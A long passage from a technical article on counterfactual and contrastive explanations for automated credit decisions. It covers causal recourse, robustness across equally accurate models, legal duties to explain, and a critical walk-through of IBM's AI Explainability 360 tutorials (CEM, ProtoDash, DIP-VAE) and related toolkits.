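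The equations are hard to get right. If she saved only 20% of her raise, her balance would be $27,000, her total would be $220,000, and the lender would refuse her again. Karimi and colleagues assume that the equations are fully known and that no hidden factor influences several features. *Redefining Counterfactual Explanations for Reinforcement Learning* (2022), a survey, reports that later work proved nobody can guarantee recourse without the full causal model. It also describes a method that needs only a diagram of which features affect which, and finds actions that work with high probability. Drawing such a diagram is much easier than writing the equations, but a lender would still have to justify it.

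A more modest remedy is to tell people what must stay the same. *Causal Explanations and XAI* (2022) defines counterfactual explanations so that each one lists the variables it holds fixed. Ignatiev and colleagues propose a version of this for formal explanations. A formal contrastive explanation only lists features, but their conjunctive counterfactual also gives the new values and the features that must keep their old ones. It guarantees a different class whatever values the remaining features take.

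One of their small examples can be recast as a lender that accepts anyone who has a guarantor, or who has both a job and savings. An applicant who has only a job will be accepted if she acquires savings and keeps the job, whether or not she finds a guarantor. If she finds a guarantor, she will be accepted even if she loses the job. The contrastive explanations, {savings} and {guarantor}, don't show this difference, although it could easily determine which option she picks. The guarantee covers only the classifier's behavior, not whether earning the savings would make her lose the job.

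### When the lender changes its model

Lenders retrain their models regularly, and an applicant may need a year to follow their advice. Barocas and colleagues report that Wachter and colleagues want the law to treat a counterfactual as a promise, so that a lender must approve an applicant who makes the recommended change even if its current model would reject her. This rule is simple and needs no new mathematics, but the lender takes on the risk that its old model was wrong.

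Even without new data, a lender could have chosen a different model that was just as accurate. Researchers call this predictive multiplicity, and they call the set of models that perform almost as well as the best one the Rashomon set. Turbal, Voitsitska and Semenova (2026), in *ElliCE*, search for the smallest change that works for every model in an approximation of this set. For a linear model with weights θ, they accept a changed input x only if

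θ · x − √(2ε xᵀH⁻¹x) ≥ t,

where t is the score needed for approval and ε is how much worse than the best model another model may be. H measures how quickly performance worsens as the weights move away from their best values. The square root is therefore the most that switching to another model in the set could lower the score.

For example, suppose two features both have a best weight of 1, ε is 0.02, and H is 100 for the first feature and 4 for the second. The first weight can range from 0.98 to 1.02, and the second from 0.9 to 1.1. The inputs (2, 0) and (0, 2) both score 2 with the best model, but their worst scores are 1.96 and 1.8. If approval requires a score of 1.9, only the first input is safe. The method therefore directs people towards features whose effect can be estimated precisely from the data.

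Turbal and colleagues report that their counterfactuals are more robust across models than those of earlier methods, and that the search is ten to a thousand times faster. But the guarantee covers only the approximated set of models. For neural networks, that set includes only models that differ in the last layer, while a real replacement might have a completely different design.

Jabbari (2026), in *Optimizing Recourse Under Predictive Multiplicity*, allows the competing models to be of different types, such as a neural network and a decision tree. The algorithm works like a game between two players. One proposes a change within the applicant's budget, and the other gives more weight to the models that score the result worst. The first player then proposes another change using the new weights. In tests on one synthetic and five real datasets, the recommended changes often led to approval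 by all the models. Larger budgets generally helped, but requiring approval from more diverse models could greatly reduce the success rate.

Sometimes no change can satisfy every model. If one model approves only people with two to four years in their job and an equally accurate one approves only people with five or more, no length of employment satisfies both. An honest adviser would then have to tell the applicant that the outcome depends on which model the lender uses. Jabbari's convergence guarantee also requires a nearly optimal answer in every round. His search for neural networks can't certify that its answers are nearly optimal, so the evidence for neural networks is experimental.

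Even when robust advice exists, it may require a larger change, because a change that has to satisfy many models can't be smaller than the smallest change that satisfies any one of them. A promise places the burden of a changing model on the lender, while a robust counterfactual places it on the applicant, who may have to save more or wait longer than the current model requires.

### Who picks the explanation

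Most loan refusals have many counterfactuals. *Axiomatic Foundations of Counterfactual Explanations* (2026) distinguishes two basic forms. Necessary reasons are concise but may not exist, while sufficient reasons always exist, but there can be very many of them, especially when features have many possible values. The lender usually chooses among the counterfactuals.

Barocas and colleagues think that this gives the lender a new kind of power. A lender also sets an interest rate, so it has to decide which loan the explanation is about. It could tell an applicant how to qualify for an expensive loan because that loan is more profitable. She might follow the advice without learning that a different change would have got her a cheaper loan. This is again the problem of choosing a foil, but here the lender chooses it and has a financial interest in the choice.

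One solution is to give the applicant several explanations and let her choose. Wachter and colleagues recommend this, and their method can produce a varied set by starting the search from different random points. This makes up for the lender's ignorance of her circumstances, because she knows whether a raise or a smaller debt is more realistic. State and colleagues go further by letting users add their own conditions to the search and refine the results in later queries. Their tool works directly on decision trees. For any other model, it analyses a tree that imitates the model, so the quality of its answers depends on how closely the tree matches the model.

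Each additional counterfactual reveals more about the model. For a linear rule with three features, three points on the decision boundary are enough to reconstruct the rule, provided they don't all lie on one line. Barocas and colleagues expect companies to resist explanations that expose their models like this. That objection is commercial, and a regulator could reasonably decide that the applicant's interest matters more.

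A dishonest lender can also manipulate which counterfactual the search finds. In *Counterfactual Explanations Can Be Manipulated*, Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (2021) studied methods that improve a candidate step by step, as CEM does. These searches can stop at a solution that is better than its neighbours but far from the best overall. The researchers trained models for which a search starting from people's real data finds recourse requiring similarly large changes from men and women. An auditor who compares the two groups would conclude that the model treats them equally. But if the lender slightly alters the men's data before searching, by half a year of age in one example, the method finds them recourse requiring much smaller changes.

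They manipulated four methods in this way on data about credit and crime, with little loss of accuracy in most cases. One of the four adds CEM's combination of penalties to the objective of Wachter and colleagues. They also tried three defences: adding random noise to the starting point, searching over fewer features and using a smaller model. All three made the manipulation less effective, but the noise and the smaller model came with lower accuracy.

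The weakness is in the search, not in the concept of a nearest counterfactual. If a method always found the nearest one, changing a man's age by half a year could shorten the distance to it by at most the same amount. An auditor who can compute exact answers would therefore detect the trick, but exact methods are practical mainly for small models.

### What the law asks for

A legal duty to explain a decision does not require giving advice that works. Wachter and colleagues argued in 2017 that the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) contained no binding right to an explanation, but proposed that companies should provide counterfactuals anyway. Other lawyers disagreed.

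The EU Court of Justice took up the question in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22), a case about a customer who was refused a mobile phone contract because of an automated credit check. In February 2025 it ruled that people can demand an explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to their data, and that a complex formula is not a sufficient explanation. The court suggested that telling the person how far different personal data would have led to a different result could be enough. This comes close to endorsing counterfactual explanations, but the explanation concerns the decision already made, so it doesn't guarantee the result of the next application.

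Article 86 of the EU's AI Act gives people a further right when a decision about them is based on certain high-risk systems, including those that assess people's creditworthiness. They are entitled to a clear and meaningful explanation of the system's role in the decision and of the decision's main elements. The article doesn't mention counterfactuals or require advice on how to get a different outcome.

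American credit law has required reasons for much longer. As Barocas and colleagues described the rules in 2019, a lender that refuses someone credit must send an adverse-action notice with the specific principal reasons, in practice no more than four. The reasons can be as brief as "length of residence", and the lender doesn't have to explain how a factor counted against the applicant. The official guidance suggests two ways to find the reasons, neither of which identifies what would have changed the decision. The lender can look for the factors on which the applicant scored furthest below the average for people who only just qualified, or below the average for all applicants.

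The refused applicant's case illustrates the difference. Suppose the average applicant has an income of 50, a debt of 20 and no missed payments. Compared with that average, her income lowers her approval score by 10 points, her debt by 10 and her missed payments by 15, so missed payments would be the first reason on her notice. That reason fairly describes what counted most against her, but clearing her record would still not get her approved.

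## How AI Explainability 360 and other toolkits implement the method

IBM Research released AI Explainability 360 (AIX360) in August 2019 with eight explanation methods, including CEM. One of its tutorials explains home-equity credit decisions to a data scientist, a loan officer and a bank customer. It uses CEM for the customer, so that the lender can tell a refused applicant what would have changed the decision.

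### Five questions that lead to CEM

Arya, Bellamy and colleagues (2020), in *One Explanation Does Not Fit All*, arrange explanation methods in a small decision tree, so that people can find one that suits their needs. In their example, a bank has refused a loan to a man called Bob, who wants to know why and what he could do to change the decision. The tree asks five questions about the explanation he wants:

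1. Does he want one explanation, or a dialogue with follow-up questions? One explanation.
2. Should it describe the data or the model? The model.
3. Should it cover the whole model or one prediction? One prediction.
4. Does the model already explain itself, or does it need a separate procedure? It needs a separate procedure, because the bank wants to keep its existing model.
5. Does he want to see similar people or features? Features.

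These answers lead to CEM. A loan officer who wants to check a recommendation would instead ask to see similar people, and the tree would lead them to ProtoDash, which selects representative examples. A bank executive who cares about the model's overall behaviour would reach ProfWeight, which uses a complex network to help train a simpler model.

Arya and colleagues put CEM in the same category of the tree as counterfactual explanations, LIME and SHAP, a method that divides a prediction's score among the features. In the first release, CEM and its image version, CEM-MAF, were the only methods in this category, so Bob had no further choice to make. The library has since added LIME and SHAP, so his five answers no longer single out CEM. The tree would need one more question to separate CEM from these two methods, which do not look for a change that would reverse the decision.

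*AI Explainability 360* (Arya, Bellamy and colleagues, 2021) reports that data scientists at a large financial institution asked separately which features drove a decision and which minimal change would alter it, a distinction the tree does not make. LIME and SHAP answered the first question, and CEM answered the second. However, the IBM team learned that its toolkit had inspired some of the institution's questions, so the questions are weak evidence of what banks would ask unprompted.

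### Why CEM counts as white-box

The code groups methods by the stage of a machine-learning project at which people use them. Each group has a base class, a template that developers extend to add a method.

| Base class | What its methods do | Methods |
|---|---|---|
| DIExplainer | describe a dataset | ProtoDash, DIP-VAE |
| DISExplainer | train a model that people can read | two kinds of rule model, and TED, which learns from written explanations |
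| LocalBBExplainer | explain one prediction through queries | LIME, SHAP |
| LocalWBExplainer | explain one prediction using the model's internals | CEM, CEM-MAF |
| GlobalWBExplainer | explain a whole model using its internals | ProfWeight |

CEMExplainer is a local white-box explainer because its search follows gradients through the classifier. The user wraps a neural network built with Keras, a Python library, in the KerasClassifier class and passes it to the explainer. AIX360's *Local Black Box Explainers* documents the wrappers for LIME and SHAP, which are local black-box methods because they generally need only the model's predictions.

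The credit tutorial introduces CEM as a way to explain "black box models", meaning models too complicated for people to follow. In the toolkit's class names, "black box" means a model that the program can only query. A bank's neural network can be too complicated for its customers to follow even though the bank's software has full access to it. CEMExplainer needs this access, so it won't work if the bank buys its scores from another company. *AI Explainability 360 v0.3.0* does not list MACEM, the version of CEM that only needs queries, among its methods.

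### The settings of a CEM search

The tutorial uses data from a competition run by FICO, the American credit-scoring company. The data cover 10,459 applications for home-equity credit, each with 23 features from the applicant's credit report. The task is to predict whether the applicant will keep up with payments over two years. The 5,459 applicants who fell at least 90 days behind at least once are labeled "bad".

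The classifier is a neural network with 23 inputs, ten hidden units and two outputs, one for each class. It has 262 parameters and correctly classifies 72.2% of the test cases. Always answering "bad" would be correct for about 52% of the whole dataset.

A search for either kind of explanation is a single function call with a dozen arguments. The table gives the tutorial's choices.

| Setting | Pertinent negative | Pertinent positive | Purpose |
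|---|---|---|---|
| Autoencoder | none | none | keeps results realistic |
| κ | 0.2 | 0.2 | lead that the required class must have |
| First value of c | 10 | 10 | weight on getting the required class |
| Values of c to try | 9 | 9 | search for a suitable weight |
| Rounds per value | 1,000 | 1,000 | length of each search |
| β | 0.1 | 10 | weight on the L1 penalty |
| γ | 100 | 100 | weight on the autoencoder's error |
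| α | 0.01 | 0.1 | described as controlling the L2 penalty |
| Threshold | 1 | 0 | below 1, turns off features at or under this value |
| Offset | 0.5 | 0.5 | tells CEM that features run from −0.5 to 0.5 |

The γ setting has no effect because there is no autoencoder, and the log of the search shows an autoencoder loss of zero throughout. The α setting is more puzzling because it doesn't seem to scale the L2 penalty. In the log, the total loss equals the class loss plus the full L2 penalty plus β times the L1 penalty. For example, one round has an L2 penalty of 0.2065, an L1 penalty of 0.8703 and a total loss of 0.2935, which is 0.2065 + 0.1 × 0.8703. If α scaled the L2 penalty, the total would be about 0.089.

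Other settings also matter a great deal. The tutorial uses a β 100 times larger for the pertinent positive than for the pertinent negative, without giving a reason. With these settings, a weight c of about 2.8 was enough to change the class in the search for the pertinent negative. For the pertinent positive, weights of 10 and 100 both failed, and the lowest successful weight in the log is about 944. A bank that used the same values for both searches could get a poor explanation or none at all.

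### Applicant 1272

The network rejects applicant 1272, with raw scores of 0.407 for "bad" and −0.392 for "good". These correspond to a probability of about 31% that the applicant will repay on time. CEM's pertinent negative changes three features.

| Feature | Application | Pertinent negative |
|---|---|---|
| External risk estimate (higher is better) | 65 | 80.84 |
| Average months on file | 52 | 65.62 |
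| Satisfactory accounts | 17 | 21.40 |

The other 20 features do not change. The new scores are −0.168 for "bad" and 0.240 for "good", which put the probability of repayment at about 60%, so the network would approve this application.

But the changes are larger than necessary. The "good" score leads by 0.408, about twice the 0.2 that κ requires. Because the network's scores change continuously, some application between the two must have a lead of exactly 0.2 and smaller increases in all three features. If the lead grew at a constant rate, about 83% of each increase would be enough, and the risk estimate would need to reach only 78. The search moves in steps and keeps the best candidate it visits, so it can overshoot.

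The explanation is also hard to use. The external risk estimate combines several risk markers into one number, so telling the applicant to raise it doesn't explain what to change. The tutorial also misdescribes the second feature when it says the loan application should have been on file for about 66 months. The feature is the average length of a person's credit history, as the tutorial correctly says elsewhere.

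Even with the correct description, the applicant can't make this change without affecting other features. Waiting 13.6 months without opening any accounts would raise the average age enough, but it would also raise the age of the oldest account from 256 months to about 270. The pertinent negative leaves the oldest account at 256 months and the newest at 15. If the applicant opened new accounts to increase the number of satisfactory ones, the average age would fall.

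An autoencoder might not have caught this problem. Plenty of people could have an oldest account of 256 months and an average of 66, so the changed profile may look realistic, but this applicant could not realistically reach it from their current file. CEM's autoencoder checks only the changed profile. To check the change as well, the method would need a model of how the features affect each other, as Karimi and colleagues proposed for recourse.

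The pertinent negative's account numbers also look odd, with 21.4 satisfactory accounts out of a total of 19. An autoencoder could discourage such combinations, although the dataset already contains some of them. One real applicant has 61 satisfactory accounts and 37 in total, so the two columns evidently don't count quite the same things. The fractional count is easier to fix, by rounding it up to 22 and checking the prediction again.

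The most serious omission for the applicant is debt. Applicant 1272 has used 57% of their available revolving credit, such as credit cards, and still owes 79% of what they originally borrowed in instalment loans. According to FICO's description of the data, risk should rise with both figures, so paying off debt is an obvious way to improve the application. CEM can't suggest this because a pertinent negative can only increase feature values.

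A developer could get around this restriction by replacing "credit used" with "credit unused" before training the network, so that paying off a card would count as an addition. The change is simple, but the developer has to know about the restriction and decide how to encode every feature.

### Applicant 9

The network approves applicant 9, and the tutorial looks for the smallest part of this application that would still get approval. The base value of each feature is its lowest value in the data, which is usually zero. CEM keeps three features in full:

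- an external risk estimate of 74
- 61 satisfactory accounts
- a record with 100% of accounts never overdue

It also lists an average of 4 months on file, down from 65. The tutorial counts this as a fourth feature, which the search greatly reduced but didn't remove. But a search over fractional values would rarely stop at exactly 4, so this may be the lowest value in the data. The tutorial gives that explanation for another feature, the code for the worst payment problem on record, which falls from 7 to 2.

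From this result, the tutorial concludes that the network would still have approved the applicant if only these features had kept their original levels. This is numerically correct, but setting the other features to their lowest values also removes the applicant's debts. The share of instalment loans still owed falls from 80% to zero, and the share of revolving credit used from 12% to zero. The result therefore doesn't show that a good payment record was enough to outweigh those debts.

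The loan officer might want to know what is enough for approval when debts are as bad as possible. A pertinent positive would show this if the base value for debt were the highest debt in the data. The AIX360 call has no argument for setting base values, which follow from how the user scales the data, so the user would again have to reverse the feature before training.

### Importance scores

CEM returns lists of feature values, which Arya and colleagues thought less experienced users might find hard to interpret. They therefore added importance scores. Let xⱼ be the original value of feature j, PPⱼ and PNⱼ its values in the pertinent positive and negative, and σⱼ its standard deviation. The scores are

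- for a pertinent positive: 1 − exp(−|PPⱼ| / σⱼ)
- for a pertinent negative: 1 − exp(−|xⱼ − PNⱼ| / σⱼ)

Both run from 0 to 1. Suppose a pertinent negative raises an applicant's income by 15, in thousands of dollars. If incomes have a standard deviation of 10, the importance of income is 1 − exp(−1.5), or 0.78. If they have a standard deviation of 30, it is only 0.39. (The tutorial's charts leave out the exponential and show the plain ratio, which ranks the features in the same order.)

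These scores measure how far CEM moved a feature relative to how much that feature varies between people, not how strongly the classifier responded. A feature close to its maximum can move only slightly, so it gets a low score even if that small change accounted for most of the classifier's response.

Another problem with the formula for pertinent positives is that it measures from zero instead of from the base value. Applicant 9's worst payment problem is at its base value of 2, so CEM has removed it from the explanation, but the formula still gives it an importance above zero. An age of 40 with a standard deviation of 10 would score 0.98 whenever CEM kept it, only because ages are large compared with their spread.

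### Models that need no separate explanation

For the data scientist, the tutorial trains two models that people can read directly. The simpler one consists of two rules and predicts "bad" if either applies:

- the risk estimate is 75 or less and there are 17 or fewer satisfactory accounts
- the risk estimate is 72 or less and there are more than 17 satisfactory accounts

Applicant 1272 has a risk estimate of 65 and 17 satisfactory accounts, so the first rule applies. The rules show that the prediction would change if the estimate were above 75, or if it were above 72 and the applicant had one more satisfactory account. Applicant 9 has an estimate of 74 and 61 satisfactory accounts, so neither rule applies. The model needs no base values, penalties or search, and it gets 69.7% of the test cases right.

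The other is a logistic regression with 36 terms, most of them simple rules, based on 14 of the original features. Its accuracy is 72.6%, 0.4 percentage points higher than the neural network's. The tutorial prepared the data for the two models separately, so this gap means little, but there is no sign that the bank would lose accuracy by using the readable model. Its weights also contain the advice that CEM couldn't provide. The share of revolving credit used has the third-largest weight, and a higher share counts against the applicant.

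FICO's competition supports the same conclusion. Arya and colleagues entered a model with two rules of three conditions each, which was about 72% accurate, compared with around 74% for the best models of any kind. FICO showed data scientists explanations of each model, asked them to predict its output, and scored their accuracy and speed. The two-rule model came first. The competition used only one dataset, and most of its 23 features already summarise a person's credit history. A short list of rules is unlikely to do as well on photographs or text. For this kind of credit decision, though, the tutorial makes a stronger case for replacing a bank's network than for explaining it with CEM.

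### Alibi, DiCE and other libraries

Seldon's Alibi library also includes CEM, along with anchors and counterfactual explanations. Its version accepts either a Keras model or any function that returns predictions, so it can work as a white-box or a black-box method. For a model built with other tools, such as a random forest, Alibi estimates the gradients numerically by querying the model.

Estimating gradients numerically can take many queries to the model. By default, Seldon's *alibi.explainers.cem module* tries ten values of c, with up to 1,000 rounds each. If every round takes at least one query per feature, a full search needs at least 230,000 queries for a credit application with 23 features, and 7.84 million for a handwritten digit with 784 pixels. As with MACEM, many of these queries may provide no information if the model is a random forest.

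Alibi also lets users set the value that counts as "no information", whereas in AIX360 that value depends on how the data is scaled. Alibi therefore makes it easier to explain the prediction for applicant 9 using a different base value for debt.

DiCE, short for Diverse Counterfactual Explanations, returns several different counterfactuals, which can lower features as well as raise them. For applicant 1272, one could have less debt and another a longer credit history. DiCE doesn't look for pertinent positives. InterpretML's *Source code for dice_ml.explainer_interfaces.explainer_base* includes a setting between 0 and 1 for how confident the classifier must be in the new class, which plays a similar role to κ. Other settings control a clean-up step meant to undo unnecessary changes after the search, which would have helped with applicant 1272, whose three increases were all too large.

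More toolkits offer counterfactuals of this kind than offer pertinent positives and negatives. Oracle's machine-learning library has a counterfactual explainer that accepts DiCE's settings, and OmniXAI, Salesforce's general explanation library, also offers counterfactuals.

The IBM team's paper *AI Explainability 360* (Arya, Bellamy and colleagues, 2020) compares AIX360 with 13 other toolkits in six categories, such as explanations of data and readable models. AIX360 covers all six, no other toolkit covers more than four, and Alibi covers one. The categories largely follow AIX360's own taxonomy, so its full coverage is unsurprising. The comparison also shows only which kinds of explanation each toolkit offers, not how well they work. Alibi's one category includes a version of CEM that accepts more kinds of model than IBM's version does.

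### Releases, users and old software

AIX360 grew from eight methods to ten when version 0.2.0 added LIME and SHAP. In 2021, Arya and colleagues announced that version 0.2.2 would follow by December with four more methods, based on counterfactuals and on tracing the influence of training data. Trusted-AI's *Releases*, the project's official list, has no entry between 0.2.1 and 0.3.0 and doesn't mention those four methods.

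Version 0.3.0 of AI Explainability 360 added support for time series and a new contrastive method, the Nearest Neighbor Contrastive Explainer. Given an applicant, the method searches a set of real applications for the closest one that the model classifies differently, using an autoencoder to measure closeness. Because it compares the applicant with a real case, it avoids combinations that no one has ever had, such as 61 satisfactory accounts and no accounts in total. But the explanation may be long, because the nearest real case could differ from the applicant in all 23 features.

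AI Explainability 360 has modest but respectable usage figures for a research library. By September 2021, it had 26,218 downloads from Python's main package site and 923 stars on GitHub. By October 2024, it had 1,623 stars, according to the open-source tracker Ecosyste.ms. These figures cover the whole library, so they don't show how many people use CEM. The LF AI & Data Foundation accepted the toolkit as an incubator project in 2020, and IBM built it into a commercial product, Cloud Pak for Data.

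The IT division of a large corporation reportedly used CEM on a model that sorted customer complaints into a few hundred categories. The model was almost 95% accurate, but staff distrusted it because no one could explain its mistakes. Arya and colleagues report that experts found about 80% of CEM's explanations of these mistakes reasonable, compared with 40% for an earlier method similar to LIME. The company then added CEM to its software for managing cloud services.

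This is a large difference, but the report doesn't give the number of complaints or experts. It is also unclear whether the extra trust was deserved. The experts felt that CEM showed most of the mistakes were acceptable, which may be right if a complaint fits two categories. But an explanation that makes a wrong answer look reasonable could make staff less likely to correct it.

According to *AI Explainability 360 v0.3.0*, most AIX360 methods run on Python 3.10, but CEM and CEM-MAF need Python 3.6, which Python's developers stopped supporting in December 2021. According to the same page, users may not be able to install CEM alongside the rule models. The credit tutorial uses both, so running all of it with this version would probably take two installations.

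The requirement was still there in October 2024, when Ecosyste.ms recorded 58 open issues and listed the latest code change as 16 July that year. Alibi's version is easier to keep running because, although Seldon wrote it for the first version of TensorFlow, the software underneath Keras, it uses a compatibility layer that later versions provide. Alibi's CEM or AIX360's nearest-neighbour method is more practical for a new project on a current system.

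### From classes to whole responses

CEM needs a list of classes, which a large language model doesn't have because it produces text. Luss, Miehling and Dhurandhar (2024) of IBM Research adapt contrastive explanation to such models in *CELL your Model*. Their method, CELL, looks for a small change to the prompt that leads to a clearly different response. In one of their examples, a model asked about right-wing conservatism replied that political trends are complex. When the prompt mentioned only conservatism, the response contradicted the original one.

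Let x₀ be the original prompt and LLM(x) the model's response to a prompt x. CELL tries to

minimise f(x₀, x) subject to g(x₀, LLM(x₀), LLM(x)) ≥ δ.

Here f counts the edits to the prompt, g scores how strongly the two responses contrast, and δ is the score they must reach. The function g replaces the change of class, and the user chooses it to fit the question. Luss and colleagues use three versions:

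- **Preference:** a separate language model estimates how helpful each response is, and g is the difference.
- **Contradiction:** another model estimates how likely the new response is to contradict the original one. From this, g subtracts the same estimate for the original response compared with itself, which should be close to zero.
- **Summaries:** g is 0.2 × a + 0.8 × (1 − b), where a is the similarity of the two prompts and b that of the two responses. If a is 0.9 and b is 0.3, the score is 0.74.

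CELL changes a prompt by hiding a word or a few consecutive words and having another language model fill the gap. It needs no base value because plausible words replace the hidden ones, but it can find only the contrasts that the other model generates.

The simpler of the two search algorithms, m-CELL, replaces each piece of the prompt in turn and scores the responses. If no score reaches δ, it keeps the best replacement and tries the remaining pieces. A prompt with 20 pieces takes at most 20 + 19 + … + 1 = 210 calls to the model. An article with 400 pieces could take 80,200 calls, which is too many for most uses.

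The main algorithm works within a fixed budget of calls. It starts from several changed prompts, some new and some from earlier rounds, and gradually concentrates on the most promising. For example, with 48 calls and eight starting prompts, it could try two variations of each prompt, then four of each of the best four results, and finally eight of each of the best two. It stops when a response reaches δ or the budget runs out.

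Luss and colleagues tested CELL on two sizes of Meta's Llama 3.1, using 500 prompts about moral questions and 500 documents to summarise. For comparison, they asked a language model to edit each prompt as little as possible so that the response would contradict the original. A language model acting as judge preferred CELL's prompts, and a classifier trained to detect contradictions found far more in the responses to CELL's prompts.

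The second result is less impressive than it sounds because CELL keeps searching until a contradiction detector gives a high enough score, while the comparison method gets one attempt. A test with a similar detector therefore favours CELL, for much the same reason that CEM's explanations were "100% effective". A fairer comparison would give both methods the same number of attempts.

Unlike ordinary classifiers, language models often generate words partly at random, so the same prompt can produce different responses. A contradiction that appears after an edit might therefore have appeared without it. The contradiction score can't rule this out because it compares the original response only with itself. Running the original prompt several times would show how often the model's responses contradict each other without an edit.

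These comparisons did not involve human participants. Luss and colleagues cite the expense and argue that the usual test, asking people to predict the output, makes no sense for language models because no one can predict what they will write. People can't predict the exact words, but they could still guess which of two edits would reverse the response, and a good explanation should make this easier.

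CELL keeps a version of CEM's pertinent negative but has no counterpart to the pertinent positive. Its edits can replace or remove words as well as add them, so its results are counterfactual explanations. CELL is now part of In-Context eXplainability 360, a separate IBM toolkit described in *ICX360* (2025). The toolkit explains a language model's responses in terms of the text that the user gave the model.

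## Explaining a dataset instead of a decision

A lender's file of past applications makes no predictions, so there is no predicted class that a change to the file could alter. An analyst may want to know what typical applicants look like or which characteristics vary between them. A manager may want to know how this year's applicants differ from last year's, who serve as the foil. AI Explainability 360's two data explainers don't use a foil. ProtoDash selects typical cases, and DIP-VAE looks for characteristics that vary between applicants.

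### Typical cases

*ProtoDash* (Gurumoorthy, Dhurandhar and Cecchi, 2017) describes a way to choose prototypes, real examples that together represent a dataset. Each prototype gets a weight, and the weighted prototypes should have nearly the same distribution as the whole dataset. The method measures the mismatch by the maximum mean discrepancy, the largest gap between the two sets' averages for any function in a chosen family. The family depends on a kernel, which scores how similar two examples are.

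For a dataset x₁, …, xₙ and prototypes zⱼ with weights wⱼ, the squared discrepancy is

(1/n²) Σᵢⱼ k(xᵢ, xⱼ) − (2/n) Σⱼ wⱼ Σᵢ k(xᵢ, zⱼ) + Σᵢⱼ wᵢwⱼ k(zᵢ, zⱼ), where every wⱼ ≥ 0.

The term with the minus sign rewards prototypes that resemble many examples, and the last term penalises prototypes that resemble each other. Trying every possible set would take too long, so ProtoDash builds one up greedily:

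1. For each remaining example, take its average similarity to the dataset and subtract its weighted similarity to the prototypes chosen so far.
2. Add the example with the highest result.
3. Recalculate all the weights to make the discrepancy as small as possible.
4. Repeat until there are enough prototypes or another one would barely help.

Suppose a file contains six identical renters and four identical homeowners, with a similarity of 1 within each group and 0.2 between them. A renter's average similarity to the file is (6 + 4 × 0.2) / 10 = 0.68, and a homeowner's is 0.52. ProtoDash first picks a renter, with a weight of 0.68. Another renter would now score 0.68 − 0.68 = 0, while a homeowner scores 0.52 − 0.2 × 0.68 = 0.384, so the next prototype is a homeowner. The best weights for the pair are 0.6 and 0.4, which match the groups' shares of the file.

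Gurumoorthy and colleagues prove that the greedy choice reduces the squared discrepancy by at least a fraction

1 − exp(−3cγ / 4C)

of the best reduction possible with the same number of prototypes. Here c and C bound how sharply the objective curves, and γ measures how close it comes to having diminishing returns, where each new prototype adds less than it would have added earlier. If all three equal 1, the guarantee is about 53%. If c is half of C and γ is 0.5, it is only 17%. In their experiments, ProtoDash did about as well as a slower algorithm that computes the exact gain from every candidate. On a retailer's data, it was more than three times faster.

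### Ten people for a national survey

AI Explainability 360's *Health and Lifestyle Survey Questions Tutorial* uses ProtoDash to summarise a US government survey. ProtoDash reduces 10,175 people's answers about income to ten prototypes with weights between 0.06 and 0.18. Eight of the ten earn wages or a salary. In the tutorial's hypothetical example, a social scientist concludes from the prototypes that most people have jobs but little savings.

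The conclusion about savings is doubtful. Four of the ten prototypes, with 46% of the total weight, have no answers to the savings questions, and these four have the highest incomes relative to the poverty line. The survey presumably asked only poorer families about savings, so the prototypes show that poorer families have little saved. A reader who overlooks the missing answers will conclude that this is true of all families.

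The tutorial's second study looks for the questionnaires that best represent income. It selects ten prototypical respondents from each of 40 questionnaires, on subjects from diet to smoking, and measures how closely their income answers match everyone's. The early childhood questionnaire gives the closest match. The tutorial presents this as a quick way to reach a finding about childhood and income that took scientists decades of research, but adds that the method is no substitute for rigorous experiments.

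The ranking places the income questionnaire's own prototypes 28th, which is an obvious fault. The code chooses prototypes after giving every possible answer its own yes/no column, but it ranks them by multiplying the raw answer codes together. If two people are both in the top income bracket (code 12), that adds 144 to their similarity. If both answer "no" (code 2) to all nine questions about sources of income, that adds 36, and if both answer "yes" (code 1) to all nine, that adds only 9. The ranking therefore depends on how the survey numbers its answers. Occupation, which came second in Gurumoorthy and colleagues' version of the study, comes 25th in the tutorial.

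Even with the arithmetic corrected, the claim about childhood would lack support. The method uses the answers about childhood only to pick the ten people, and the score then depends on those people's weights and income answers. Any ten people with a suitable spread of incomes would score well, so the study needs a comparison with ten people drawn at random.

### Similar cases for one applicant

ProtoDash can also represent a single application instead of a whole file, which is the use that Arya and colleagues recommend for loan officers.

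The credit tutorial in AI Explainability 360 does this for applicant 1272, whom the neural network refused. ProtoDash searches the training applications that the network also classified as "bad" and returns five prototypes. The main one has a weight of 0.78, and none of the others has more than 0.09. To show how alike two people are on a feature, the tutorial uses

exp(−|x − z| / σ),

where x and z are their values and σ is the standard deviation among the five prototypes. The main prototype scores above 0.9 on 10 of the 23 features.

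Five people are too few to set the scale σ for each feature. One of them has 66 credit inquiries in six months, which raises σ for that feature to about 26. The applicant has five inquiries and the main prototype has none, yet their similarity on this feature is 0.83. With a σ of 2, it would be 0.08.

The tutorial also suggests that the officer will see a group of refused applicants with similar "delinquency" (late payment) behaviour and refuse this one too. Six of the ten close matches concern late payments, but neither person has any. A clean record counts in an applicant's favour, so it can't be why the network refused them both.

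The explanation for applicant 8, whom the network approved, is more convincing. Like the applicant, the main prototype has almost no debt, and low debt is a plausible reason to approve someone. But the officer has to supply that reason, because ProtoDash finds similarities and doesn't determine which of them affected the prediction. All five prototypes also have the same predicted class as the applicant. To find out what separates applicant 1272 from people who got a loan, the officer would need to see similar applications that the network approved.

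### What varies in a dataset

*Variational Inference of Disentangled Latent Concepts from Unlabeled Observations* (Kumar, Sattigeri and Balakrishnan, 2017) introduced DIP-VAE, which is designed to find separate factors of variation, such as the size and position of an object in a set of images. It is a variational autoencoder, in which one neural network (the encoder) turns each image into a short list of numbers and another (the decoder) rebuilds the image from them. After training, a user can change one number and see how the rebuilt image changes. If only the object's size changes, that number represents size.

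An ordinary variational autoencoder maximises a quantity called the ELBO, which rewards accurate rebuilding and penalises lists that stray from a standard distribution of independent numbers. Even so, one number may end up controlling both size and position. DIP-VAE discourages this with two penalties. If C is the covariance matrix of the encoder's average outputs across the dataset, the main version maximises

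ELBO − λ_od Σ_{i≠j} Cᵢⱼ² − λ_d Σᵢ (Cᵢᵢ − 1)².

The λ_od penalty discourages numbers that rise and fall together. For two numbers with a covariance of 0.5, the penalty is 2 × 0.5² × λ_od, or half of λ_od. The λ_d penalty keeps each variance near 1, because otherwise the encoder could lower the covariances by shrinking its outputs. As *A Sober Look at the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2020) explains, these penalties replace a comparison of the full distributions, which is too hard to compute.

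Low covariance doesn't make the factors meaningful. Suppose size and position are independent, each with a standard normal distribution, and define

a = (size + position) / √2 and b = (size − position) / √2.

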